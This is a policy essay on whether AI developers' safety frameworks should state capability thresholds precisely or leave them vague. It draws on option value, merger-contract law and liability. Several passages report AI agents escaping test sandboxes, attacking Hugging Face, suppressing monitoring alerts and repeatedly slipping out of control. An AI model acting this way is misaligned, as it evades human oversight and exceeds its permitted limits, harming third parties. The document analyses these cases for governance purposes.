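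OpenAI resolved its uncertainty about a cyber threshold much faster. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level of the company's framework (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on protected targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, it concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

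The evidence for that conclusion shows how a test can become too easy to measure further gains. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model's training data might have contained the answers, a problem called contamination, so it built a new version from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also broke out of a protected browser and gained full control of a protected operating system.

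If OpenAI had tied its threshold to ExploitBench, the threshold would have stopped being useful once Astra got a perfect score, because the test could not distinguish Astra from any stronger model. The threshold's vaguer wording about "many" "hardened" systems still applied after the test changed. This is probably the best practical example in favour of describing a danger in words and deciding later how to measure it.

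Cyber tests probably produced a result within four weeks because an attack on software either works or fails, and testers can safely find out which. Nobody can try out a biological weapon this way. The chance that tests mature in time may therefore be high for cyber thresholds and low for biological ones, which would make an open clause easier to defend for cyber thresholds.

Each stronger model can outgrow the tests that worked for the last one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed cybersecurity and biology among the areas where the company had "mature evaluations". Sixteen months later, OpenAI was building a new cybersecurity test because it could not trust a perfect score on the old one. A developer that promises to set a numerical threshold once testing has matured may therefore never reach that point.

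Most of this evidence comes from the developers, who have an interest in calling their tests immature if they want more freedom. But in the cases of Opus 4 and Astra, their doubts about the tests led them to adopt stricter safeguards, and a company is unlikely to invent doubts that cost it money.

There is less evidence on the bias *b*. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, although he did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have required a pause in development. Williams and Freund also describe this as a perverse incentive in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI.

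This testimony counts against fixed commitments as well as open ones. The pressure Karnofsky described came from a policy with demanding consequences, and it affected the judgement of whether a model had crossed the threshold. Softer consequences might make a developer more honest about its models, which would lower *b*. But they would also make an honest judgement less useful, because it would require less of the developer.

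### Which mistake can the developer undo?

In Arrow and Fisher's problem, development was the irreversible act, so the value of waiting counted in favour of preserving the land. A developer using the same argument for open wording has to show that setting a strict threshold is irreversible. Experience with ASL-3 suggests that it can be reversed. When Anthropic announced the safeguards, it said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. OpenAI held back a large training run for Astra's successors, then restarted it on 28 August. By contrast, nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights or reverse the deaths from a biological attack.

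An open clause is harder to justify when the potential harm is greater. If releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 1,000 in the example instead of 100, the strict threshold still has an expected loss of 20, but an open clause has an expected loss of 500*b* if tests mature in time. The clause is then worthwhile only if *b*, the probability that the developer ignores bad news, is below 4%.

Caution can also do permanent harm. An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis points out that both the benefits and the costs of a policy may be irreversible. Anthropic gave a reason of this kind for softening its commitments. It argued that if it slowed down while rivals did not, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, and a company that has lost its lead may not regain it. If that risk raised the cost of an unnecessary safeguard in the example from 40 to 80, the open clause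 would be worthwhile up to a *b* of 0.8. The disagreement is therefore partly a factual one about how much harm a delay does and whether the developer can recover from it. A developer that relies on this argument should say which safeguards would delay it, because many would not. Anthropic, for example, expected its ASL-3 filters to add only moderate computing costs.

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, used option value to argue that governments should hold off on AI bills. His best point was that waiting does not leave a gap in the law, because regulators can already use consumer protection, product recalls and the courts. Negligence law gives some of the same support to frameworks that leave thresholds open. He also argued that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. But detection helps only if it comes early enough to act on, and a developer that leaves its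 threshold open has not said when it will act.

### Someone has to learn and then decide

Fisher and Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher had assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whatever the owner decides. A landowner can wait for news about land values without paying for it. But knowledge about dangerous abilities comes largely from tests that somebody, often the developer, has to design and fund. A test that might show the truth is 50 can cost the developer sales, so an open clause may weaken its interest in running the test. That would make tests less likely to mature, even though the clause was left open to make use of them.

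A developer can also gain from delay when nobody learns anything. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, a reply to Fisher, divides the Dixit-Pindyck value into the value of new information and the value of postponement, which exists even without uncertainty. A company that puts off a $10 million security upgrade for a year can use the money for something else that year. Its preference for an open clause is therefore weak evidence that it intends to learn.

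Anthropic's policy shows what can happen when a developer leaves its later commitments open. In 2023 the company deliberately left the safeguards for ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it understood more powerful models. It added some detail in March 2025, including new thresholds for weapons and AI research. But in February 2026 it described the higher levels as still largely undefined, and its new policy replaced them with a different structure. Anthropic had learned a good deal in those two and a half years, including that some of the safeguards it had in mind might be impossible for one company to achieve, but the old policy set no deadline for turning that knowledge into commitments.

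Karnofsky concluded from the same history that binding commitments were harder to get right than he had once believed, though he accepted that vague policies leave room for motivated reasoning. For example, security staff focused on protecting model weights to meet ASL-3, and he worried that they had neglected many duller improvements. He also found that a non-binding goal could drive work inside the company if it was ambitious and achievable. His examples support leaving the choice of safeguards open for longer than the choice of threshold. They give less support to the wording "may consider", which sets no goal for staff to work towards.

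The option value of waiting for better evidence can justify an open clause only if the clause names who will gather the evidence, when they will report, and what decision the developer will base on the report. "We may consider pausing deployment as appropriate" specifies none of these. It keeps the developer's options open even after the evidence has arrived, when there is no more information to wait for.

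### Provisional thresholds

A developer can keep most of the option value with much less discretion by setting the strict threshold now and stating how it can change. An invented clause might read: "We will apply enhanced safeguards to any model that scores 50 or more. We will raise this threshold only after an independent reviewer confirms that the published evidence supports a higher one." If the tests mature and show that the threshold should be 80, the developer can raise it and stop spending money on unnecessary safeguards. Otherwise, the threshold stays at 50.

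Suppose that the tests mature half the time and that *b* is 0.5, so the developer would act on bad news only half the time. The expected cost is 20 with a fixed threshold of 50 and 30 with an open clause. Under the provisional clause, a biased developer also has to get a false claim past the reviewer. If it succeeds one time in five, the effective bias is 0.1 and the expected cost is 14. Before counting the reviewer's fee, the provisional clause does better than the fixed threshold, even with a developer too biased to be trusted with an open clause.

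An expiry date can have the same effect, but only if it applies to a permission rather than to the threshold. If the threshold lapses at the end of 2027, a developer that has done no further research ends up with no threshold. But a developer whose permission is due to lapse, such as permission to release, without enhanced safeguards, models that score between 50 and 80, has to produce evidence to keep it.

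Developers have already used wording like this. The policy under which Anthropic activated ASL-3 required stronger safeguards for models that had reached a threshold and for models that the company had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below one. Anthropic therefore did not have to settle whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold before deciding which safeguards to apply. A precise threshold is also easier to undo than the word "irreversible" implies, since SB 53 lets a developer amend its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons three months after adopting version 3.0 of its policy.

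A strict default works less well when nobody can provide the safeguards it requires. Anthropic could meet ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. For higher levels, it cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". A provisional threshold that required such security would stop development until someone invented it. If testers could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, development might stop over a danger that did not exist. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause before it had to decide whether to stop. The case for open wording is strongest here, because the default would be very expensive and the tests are least able to show whether it is necessary. But a wrong decision would also do the most harm here.

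## What merger agreements show about vague terms that bind

When one company agrees to buy another, the sale typically closes two to four months later, once shareholders and regulators have approved it. The seller runs the business in the meantime, and the business may decline. Almost all large merger agreements therefore contain a material adverse change clause, which lets the buyer withdraw if the target company's condition worsens materially. Expert lawyers on both sides negotiate these clauses with billions of dollars at stake, yet they rarely specify how much worse counts as "material".

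### Precise contracts with a vague way out

When Pfizer agreed in 2009 to buy Wyeth, another drug company, for about $68 billion, Wyeth promised not to buy stakes in other businesses worth more than $50 million each or $200 million in total, and not to hire anyone with a base salary of $215,000 or more. Pfizer could withdraw after a change that was "materially adverse" to Wyeth's finances, assets or operations, but the contract gave no figure for how large that change had to be.

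Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, used this agreement to ask why merging companies rarely let the buyer withdraw if the target's share price, revenue or reported earnings fall by a stated percentage, when such a condition would be easy to write. The $2.65 billion purchase of Goodman Global had a numerical condition, which required the company to earn at least $255 million in 2007 before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. Lawyers recommended such numbers after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and again after the 2008 credit crisis, but few deals adopted them. Drafting costs explain little of this, because arguing over the right percentage would be a small expense beside a $68 billion purchase.

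Self-interest may explain some of the vagueness. Investment bankers often earn their fee only if the parties sign, so they have little interest in raising a question that might stop the deal. A seller that asks for a precise exit clause may also look as if it expects trouble. But the same negotiators do discuss what happens if a deal fails. Pfizer's contract set a fee of $4.5 billion for withdrawing in certain circumstances. Choi and Triantis asked why people who could agree on that amount would be so vague about the event that frees the buyer from the deal.

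### How the cost of a lawsuit can help

Measures that are easy to check are often wrong. A target's share price may fall because the whole market fell, and a company that has just lost its best customers may still report a good quarter. If the contract relies on such a number, a seller with a damaged business can sometimes force the sale through at no cost because the number still looks healthy.

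Under a vague clause, the expense of suing filters out weak claims. A seller that wants to force the sale has to sue and pay for the lawsuit before it knows the result. The court may be wrong, but if it is right more often than not, a seller that knows its business is damaged is less likely to win than one whose business is sound, and may decide that suing is not worth the money.

This can give the seller a reason to look after the business before the sale closes. In Choi and Triantis's example, a sound business is worth $100 million to the buyer and $80 million to the seller, while a damaged one is worth $50 million and $40 million, respectively. The seller can prevent the damage by spending $40 million on things a court would find hard to check, such as customer relations and staff morale. The spending is efficient because it adds $50 million to what the buyer receives.

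The example compares three contracts. An unconditional contract obliges the buyer to go ahead whatever happens. A precise one lets the buyer withdraw if a measure such as the share price is low, and this measure reflects the true state of the business 75% of the time. A vague one lets the buyer withdraw after a "material adverse change". A lawsuit over that phrase costs each side 25, and the court is right only 60% of the time. If the buyer can withdraw from buying a damaged business, the two sides agree on a new price of 50. At an original price of 100, the seller's returns are:

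| Contract | Seller spends 40 on the business | Seller spends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 60 | 100 |
| Precise | 60 | 62.5 |
| Vague | 60 | 50 |

Under the precise contract, a seller that spends nothing still has a 25% chance that the measure looks healthy and the buyer must pay 100. Its average return is 62.5 (0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 100), so it does better by neglecting the business. Spending the 40 would pay off only if the price exceeded 103.33, and no buyer would pay that for a business worth 100. Buyers can work this out, so they will offer only 50 under either the precise or the unconditional contract.

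Under the vague contract, a seller that let the business decline would have to sue to get the original price. Winning would give it 100 for a business now worth 40 to it, a gain of 60, but it would have only a 40% chance of winning, and suing would cost 25. Its expected result would be 0.4 × 60 − 25, or −1, so it would not sue and would have to accept 50. Spending the 40 to prevent the decline leaves it with 60, so it spends the money. The clause that relies on a court works better than the one that relies on the share price, without anyone going to court, even though a court is less accurate and more expensive.

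The clause can also help a buyer judge a seller before signing. Suppose some sellers have hidden problems that make their business worth 60 to the buyer instead of 100. If sellers can signal quality only through their asking price, buyers have to refuse four out of five offers at 100 to deter sellers with hidden problems from asking that much. With a measure that is 75% accurate, buyers have to refuse one in five. With the vague clause, they can accept every offer, because a seller with hidden problems would expect to win only 20 from a lawsuit that costs 25.

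The third use is to end deals that no longer make sense because the business has become worth more to the seller than to the buyer, when only the seller knows this. The vague clause has a very small advantage here. Sellers with sound businesses do have to sue to show that they are sound, and in Choi and Triantis's example the expected loss is 11.3 with the vague clause and 11.88 with the precise one. Somewhat higher legal costs would make the precise clause better.

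### How much a lawsuit must cost

The filter works only if suing costs more than a seller with a weak case expects to win and less than a seller with a strong case expects to win. If *S* is the amount at stake, *L* is the seller's legal cost and *q* is the chance that the court is right, the condition is:

(1 − *q*) × *S* < *L* < *q* × *S*

With a stake of 60 and a court that is right 60% of the time, the lawsuit has to cost between 24 and 36. At 23, the seller that neglected its business would expect to gain 1 by suing, and could use the threat of a lawsuit to demand much more than 50. Choi and Triantis call the workable range fairly broad, but its width depends on how often the court is right. If the court is right 80% of the time, the lawsuit can cost between 20% and 80% of the stake. If it is right 55% of the time, the range narrows to between 45% and 55%.

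Parties can change the stake by fixing in advance what the buyer owes if it withdraws without good reason, or change the cost by choosing arbitration. They can also make the loser pay both sides' costs. A cost of 21 each would normally be too low to discourage a weak claim worth 24 on average, but if the loser pays, the claim's expected value falls to −1.2.

Choi and Triantis wanted to show that vagueness *could* work this way, and did not compare it with every other solution. They accepted that a precise term would have the same effect if proving the facts were expensive enough. The benefit comes from costly enforcement, so their argument supports vague wording only where vagueness is a convenient way to make enforcement costly.

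### How judges gave "material" a meaning

In 2001, Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many of the largest merger disputes, had to decide what "material" meant in a merger agreement clause. Tyson Foods had agreed to buy the meat producer IBP, then tried to withdraw after IBP's quarterly earnings fell 64% from a year earlier. Taking the perspective of a reasonable buyer with a long-term view, the court held that the clause covered unknown events that substantially threatened the target's earning power for a "durationally significant" period. It found that one bad quarter did not meet this standard and ordered Tyson to complete the purchase.

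In 2008 the court applied that test when Hexion tried to avoid buying Huntsman, a chemicals company. Huntsman's earnings had fallen 3% in a year and were forecast to fall another 7%, but the court found no material adverse change. It also held that the party trying to escape a contract normally has to prove that such a change occurred.

No buyer met this test in Delaware until 2018, when the court released the German company Fresenius from its $4.75 billion agreement to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs. Hwang (2022), in *Collaborative Intent*, called the decision unprecedented and described the anxiety it caused among dealmakers. Many expected withdrawing to become easier. But five years after the decision, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Mythical Adverse Effect*, the law professor Naveen Thomas wrote that Akorn was still the only case in which a buyer had established a material adverse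 effect in Delaware, even though the pandemic fell within those five years.

Courts' reading of "material" is now much more predictable than the word suggests. A lawyer can advise a client that a bad quarter is not enough for a buyer to get out of the deal, and that the buyer will have to prove lasting damage. The parties chose not to define the term, and courts gave it this meaning, as defenders of standards expect. But that took years of expensive cases, which settled more about what is not material than about what is.

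The strictness of the Delaware courts also weakens the filter in Choi and Triantis's model, because even a consistent court does little to separate sellers if nearly all of them win. Suppose sellers win 95% of the time when the business is sound and 85% of the time when it is damaged. A lawsuit would then have to cost between 85% and 95% of the stake for only the sellers of sound businesses to find it worth suing.

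### Why lawyers keep negotiating the clause

Definitions of a material adverse effect have nearly tripled in average length over two decades. Most of the added text consists of exceptions for events such as recessions or changes in the law, and further exceptions to those exceptions. In his CLS Blue Sky Blog post, Thomas argues that drafting this text is wasteful. Parties almost never change the words "material adverse effect", yet those words usually decide the case in Delaware. The exceptions don't matter if the effect is not material. He recommends a standard definition, such as the one in the American Bar Association's model agreement, so that lawyers can use their bargaining power on terms that matter.

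His evidence is the pattern of Delaware rulings and an analysis of what each side gains from the exceptions. This evidence is strong for Delaware and weaker elsewhere. When the retailer Finish Line tried to avoid buying Genesco, a Tennessee court relied on a negotiated exception. It found that Genesco's decline resulted from general economic conditions, which the contract excluded, so it did not decide whether the decline was material.

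Thomas also describes the effects of costly litigation much less favorably. A buyer that publicly claims a material adverse effect can damage the target's reputation, and the seller cannot get the case dismissed quickly because materiality depends on so many facts. Sellers that would probably win at trial therefore often settle for a lower price. Knowing this, buyers make weak claims. In terms of Choi and Triantis's model, suing has become too expensive for sellers with strong cases as well as those with weak ones.

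Settlement prices alone don't show how often buyers get a price cut because the clause justifies it and how often they get one by threatening a long case. In 2007 the investment firm Lone Star invoked the clause against Accredited Home Lenders, and the price fell from about $400 million to $295 million. Accredited had just disclosed that it might not survive as a business, so the clause may have served its purpose. But a buyer with a weak claim could have won a similar cut by threatening a long case.

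Some vague terms may not be strategic. Hwang interviewed about two dozen lawyers and businesspeople who lead negotiations inside companies. They described seeking agreement from finance, human resources, technical teams and others before meeting the other side. One general counsel said leaving a term vague was sometimes the only way to make all these departments comfortable. Others wanted room to perform badly without breaching the contract. A company that serviced government vehicles had to return them within three days, and its lawyer added "subject to parts availability and factors beyond our control".

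Hwang found her interviewees by asking participants to suggest others, so their answers cannot show how common these motives are. Her examples of vagueness that gives a company flexibility also came from service contracts, and several people said that senior executives take more control of mergers, so her findings apply more to ordinary business contracts than to material adverse change clauses. They may apply quite well to safety frameworks, since an AI company's researchers, security staff and product managers could all accept "significant uplift" without agreeing on what it means. That would leave the same gap in the text as vagueness chosen for efficiency or to escape liability.

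### What a safety framework lacks

The merger cases show that a vague term can bind. Tyson had to buy a company it no longer wanted, so an Attorney General who sues a developer over "significant uplift" might win. But Choi and Triantis's argument that vagueness improves a contract depends on conditions that safety frameworks mostly do not meet.

In their example, a buyer that sees a weak contract offers 50 instead of 100, so the seller pays for the bad wording. The people whom a dangerous model might harm cannot respond this way. Wyeth also could not have changed the definition of a material adverse effect after signing, whereas SB 53 lets a developer rewrite a threshold that its next model is about to cross. A large customer could partly fill both gaps by making a particular version of the framework part of its contract and paying less if the text is weak.

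The more serious difference is who has to sue. When a buyer withdraws from a merger, the seller decides whether to pay for a lawsuit. The seller knows the true state of its business, so its decision reveals something about what it knows. Under SB 53, the developer knows how dangerous its model is and how carefully it tested the model, but the Attorney General decides whether to sue. Legal costs may discourage the Attorney General from suing careful and careless developers alike. Employee reports and the outside audits in Illinois's act could narrow this gap in knowledge.

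A contract could also copy the merger arrangement directly. For example, it could let a government agency that buys access to a model stop paying if the developer's safeguards become materially weaker than its framework describes. The developer would then have to sue for its money. If $10 million were at stake and courts were right 60% of the time, a lawsuit costing between $4 million and $6 million would be worthwhile only if the developer had maintained its safeguards. The agency could abuse this power, as Thomas says buyers do, especially if it had found a cheaper supplier. It would have less reason to do so while it still wanted the model.

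SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation does not fit the model either. With the same court, a strong case is worth at most $600,000 on average and a weak one $400,000, and a dispute between experts about biological weapons could easily cost more than that. An Attorney General does not sue for profit and may bring an important case at a loss or drop a strong one for lack of staff, but then the relation between cost and stake no longer separates strong cases from weak ones. The fine is also small for the developer. Even for the smallest developer under the adherence duty, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, whereas a seller in the merger example that neglects its business loses half the price. Larger penalties or payments fixed by contract could raise the stake.

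No court has yet ruled on the wording of a safety framework, and rulings may come slowly. Delaware's cases exist because companies with billions of dollars at stake kept bringing them, and each ruling helped people interpret many other merger agreements because nearly all of them contain the same words. If each developer defines "significant uplift" in its own way, a ruling on one framework will be less useful for interpreting another. Thomas's case for a standard definition is therefore stronger for safety frameworks than for mergers, where the central words are already standard. Judges would also have to decide whose view of "significant" counts. The Delaware court used the view of a reasonable buyer, the party the clause protected. The equivalent for a framework would be the view of a reasonable member of the public, but a developer would probably argue for that of a reasonable developer.

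Even with all of these conditions in place, merger practice would support only some kinds of vague wording. Merger lawyers are vague about which events free the buyer from the deal, but they specify the consequences, often to the dollar. A developer following this pattern could write that it *will* pause if a model gives novices "significant uplift", but would not write "if we determine" or "we may consider". Similar wording in the Pfizer-Wyeth merger agreement would have let Wyeth decide whether its own business had declined, and Pfizer would have had no reason to sign.

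## The case that liability rewards developers for promising less

A developer writes its safety framework alone, so it can choose the wording that exposes it to the least liability. A lawyer protecting the company will prefer sentences that sound responsible but commit it to little. How well this incentive explains vague frameworks depends on how much liability the vague wording avoids.

### When vague wording pays

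Take a developer choosing between "we will pause if the gap reaches 20 points" and "we will pause if uplift is significant". It may one day want to release a model that has passed 20 points. The vague clause pays if:

*p* × *d* × *F* × *r* > *K*

Here *p* is the chance that the developer does something the precise clause forbids, *d* is the chance that the Attorney General finds out, and *F* is the penalty. *r* is how much the vague clause lowers the chance that a court finds against the developer. *K* is the credit the developer loses with customers, staff and officials by publishing the vague clause.

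Suppose *p* is 0.3, *d* is 0.5 and *F* is $1 million, the most that California's SB 53 allows for one violation. Suppose also that a court would certainly find a breach of the precise clause but would be only 20% likely to find a breach of the vague one, so *r* is 0.8. The vague clause then saves the developer $120,000 in expected penalties. The smallest company that the adherence duty covers takes in that much in about two hours, and losing one cautious customer could easily cost it more. Even if the state could prove fifty violations, the saving would be $6 million, just over 1% of that company's annual revenue.

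A small fine also makes precise promises cheap to break. If pausing would cost the developer $50 million, it could release the model anyway and expect to pay $500,000, so it has little reason to avoid making a precise promise. SB 53's fine alone therefore hardly explains why companies of this size would write vague frameworks. If fear of liability shapes the wording, most of that fear must come from other laws.

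### Liabilities larger than the fine

People harmed by an attack that a model made possible could sue the model's developer for negligence. A company's own policy does not usually settle how much care the law requires, but a jury that hears the company ignored its own 20-point limit may be more likely to find the release careless. Suppose a departure has a 1% chance of leading to a $1 billion claim, and the precise clause raises the chance of losing that claim by 20 percentage points. With *p* still at 0.3, vague wording saves an expected $600,000, five times as much as it saves on the fine.

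Investors can sue too, if a company misled them about its safety practices and its shares fell when the truth came out. For a company worth $1 trillion, a 1% fall is $10 billion. The damages might be much smaller than that, but they could still be far larger than any penalty under SB 53.

State laws against deceptive business practices have already produced lawsuits over AI safety claims. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company's misrepresentations about ChatGPT were partly to blame for harms to its users. According to PPC Land (2026), the complaint has ten counts, names chief executive Sam Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. These harms differ from the catastrophes that frameworks address, but the case shows that a state may treat a company's safety claims as statements to consumers. MLex's *Attorney alleging OpenAI abandoned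 safety efforts says US states can regulate AI* (2025) describes a similar private lawsuit in Hawaii over OpenAI's safety commitments. As of August 2025, before any state legally required developers to follow their own frameworks, OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the case.

Injunctions change the calculation most, because they can force a developer to keep a promise it could otherwise break by paying a fine. If a court would enforce the $50 million pause in the example, the saving from vague wording for a single violation rises from $120,000 to $6 million.

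SB 53 still matters to all these cases because it makes the developer publish the document that plaintiffs will quote. If the framework is precise, plaintiffs can compare what the company did with a written limit, whichever law they sue under.

### Vague standards can also cause too much caution

Vague wording doesn't always reduce a developer's burden. In *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, Craswell and Calfee (1986) studied how people behave when they do not know how much care a court will demand. These people have a reason to take extra care, because it lowers their chance of losing in court, but also a reason to take too little, because a court might excuse them anyway. The paper found that the first effect tends to be stronger when the uncertainty is mild and the second when it is severe.

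An invented example shows both results. A developer can test a model for 6, 10 or 12 weeks, at $1 million a week, and an adverse finding costs it $10 million. A precise framework promises 10 weeks. A mildly vague one promises "thorough testing", which courts would certainly not find in 6 weeks, would find in 10 weeks half the time, and would certainly find in 12. Under a very vague one, courts are so unpredictable that the chance of an adverse finding is 60% after 6 weeks, 50% after 10 and 45% after 12. The developer's expected total costs, in millions of dollars, are:

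| Weeks of testing | Precise promise | Mildly vague promise | Very vague promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 16.5 |

The developer tests for 10 weeks under the precise promise, 12 under the mildly vague one and 6 under the very vague one. If the penalty for an adverse finding were more than $40 million, it would test for 12 weeks even under the very vague promise, because each extra week would reduce its expected liability by more than the week cost. No court has yet interpreted a safety framework, so phrases like "significant uplift" are probably closer to the very vague promise for now.

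Craswell and Calfee treated the uncertainty as something the law imposes, but a developer chooses the wording of its own framework. In the table, the precise promise costs the developer the least, $10 million against $12 million for either vague one. A precise promise of only 6 weeks would cost just $6 million and carry no legal risk. So liability on its own rewards a low promise more than a vague one. But everyone can see how low a low promise is, whereas "thorough testing" may earn the company the same credit as a strict promise.

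Wording that leaves a decision to the developer protects it better than a vague term like "significant". If a developer promises "the testing we consider sufficient", it can stop testing after 6 weeks with very little risk that a court will find the testing insufficient. Liability therefore explains the use of "if we determine" and "may consider" better than it explains the use of "significant".

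### Assurances too general to be false

Courts sometimes protect vague statements from liability. American law calls a claim "puffery" if it is so general that no reasonable person would rely on it. "We take safety seriously" is a typical example. By contrast, "Two engineers watch every test run" is a factual claim that staff schedules could prove false.

A federal appeals court applied this idea to corporate compliance in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019). Cigna, a health insurer, had told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with government rules, and it had stressed integrity in its code of ethics. In 2016 regulators barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers because of serious compliance failures. Shareholders sued when the share price fell, but the court upheld the dismissal of their case because the statements were too generic for investors to rely on. It also noted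 that some of the statements came with warnings about how complicated the rules were.

A developer's lawyer could learn from the Cigna case to write "we maintain robust processes for managing catastrophic risk, a rapidly evolving field". Like Cigna's statements, this sentence combines a general claim with a warning about complexity. A description of the actual processes would tell readers more, but it would also give plaintiffs more to disprove.

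But *Singh* concerned investors, who can study a company's accounts and diversify their holdings. Members of the public know much less about how an AI company tests its models, so a court might find it more reasonable for them to rely on what the company tells them. SB 53 also has its own ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and no court has decided whether the puffery defence applies to that ban. The defence is also awkward for a company that wants credit for its framework, because the company would have to tell a court that no sensible person would rely on the assurances it had been giving customers and officials.

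### California's suit against OpenAI

California is now testing how much protection general assurances give. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after AI agents that the company was testing in July escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* also describes one claim under each of those two laws. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices as well as deceptive ones, so the state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its unfair competition claim. But the state requests a penalty of $2,500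 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. The two companies named as defendants would each need 200 violations for their combined penalties to reach $1 million, though a court could reach that total quickly if it counted a violation for every customer who saw a misleading statement.

The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), it is also seeking court orders that would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. For a company of OpenAI's size, such orders could matter more than the penalties.

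SB 53 may have been a poor fit. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the act did not cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, considers this a mistake. The act's definition of catastrophic risk covers only mass casualties or very large losses, but the adherence duty applies even if nobody is hurt. If OpenAI had clearly broken a precise promise in its framework, a claim under SB 53 would have been fairly simple to bring. The act's absence from the caption may mean that the state saw no such promise, or only that it thought the older laws offered better remedies.

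According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments "under strict control and with constant oversight". The state also cites assurances of robust monitoring and of secure research environments, or sandboxes, that could keep models from escaping and causing damage. These are the complaint's summaries, and OpenAI's exact words will matter. "Robust" is close to the language that protected Cigna. "Constant" is easier to disprove, because any lapse in oversight would contradict it. A claim that a sandbox can contain a model is also hard to dismiss as puffery after the model has escaped.

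The state has an easier task than Cigna's shareholders did, because under the Unfair Competition Law it generally has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public, not that a particular person relied on it and lost money. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. Proof of that would help show that the public assurances were misleading, and the claim resembles one for breach of an adherence duty that covers unpublished documents. A lawyer at another developer might respond by putting fewer policies in writing.

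In its nuisance claim, the state argues that OpenAI's testing put the public at risk and that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. This claim does not depend on promises. For it, *r* in the drafting inequality is close to zero, because a vaguer framework would not have made the testing any safer.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In the statement quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also quotes him promising that OpenAI will keep working with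 the Attorney General's office. In these statements, Pusateri defends the company's conduct since July but does not address whether its earlier assurances were accurate.

No court has ruled on the allegations. If the state wins its claim about "constant oversight" but loses its claim about "robust monitoring", developers will have a stronger reason to prefer the vaguer phrase. Winning both claims would make vague assurances much riskier for developers than *Singh* suggests.

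### Does the false-statement rule discourage candour?

The simplest way for a developer to avoid making a false statement is to make fewer statements. For example, its researchers might want to publish an estimate that there is a 10% chance a new model has reached a biological threshold. If the model turns out to have reached it, the state might accuse the company of playing down the danger. SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which ought to protect an honest estimate. But the company might have to pay lawyers to prove that the exemption applies, and it can avoid that expense by leaving the estimate out.

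One reply is that SB 53 limits what a developer can leave out. A developer that stays silent in its framework or risk summaries to avoid a misleading statement breaks its duty to disclose. Liability therefore mainly discourages disclosures the act leaves optional, such as research papers, accounts of near misses and any detail beyond a minimal summary. Losing these still matters, because the act does not say how detailed a summary must be.

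California's suit gives some support to both sides. According to the Associated Press, Bonta used OpenAI's own disclosures against it, citing its report that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Another company's lawyers may well advise against publishing similar findings.

However, withholding information also hurt OpenAI. The complaint accuses the company of refusing to give investigators details of incidents, after it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office says it has an incomplete picture of the problem because its questions went unanswered. A developer therefore gains less from withholding information if it expects to be investigated.

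### How changes to the law would affect the wording

A reform that makes it easier to punish developers can give them more reason to write vaguely. The table starts from the $120,000 saving and changes one feature of the law at a time, using invented figures for the effects.

| Change to the law | Assumed effect | Saving from vague wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $120,000 |
| Larger fine | Penalty rises to $10 million | $1,200,000 |
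| Audits | Chance of detection rises to 0.9 | $216,000 |
| Stronger whistleblower protection | Chance of detection rises to 0.9, and chance of an adverse finding under vague wording rises to 0.6 | $108,000 |
| Good-faith defence for departures | Chance of an adverse finding halves under both wordings | $60,000 |
| Penalty for missing content | Vague text has a 20% chance of a separate $1 million fine | −$80,000 |
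| Cheap amendment | Developer amends its framework in two-thirds of the cases where it would have departed | $40,000 |

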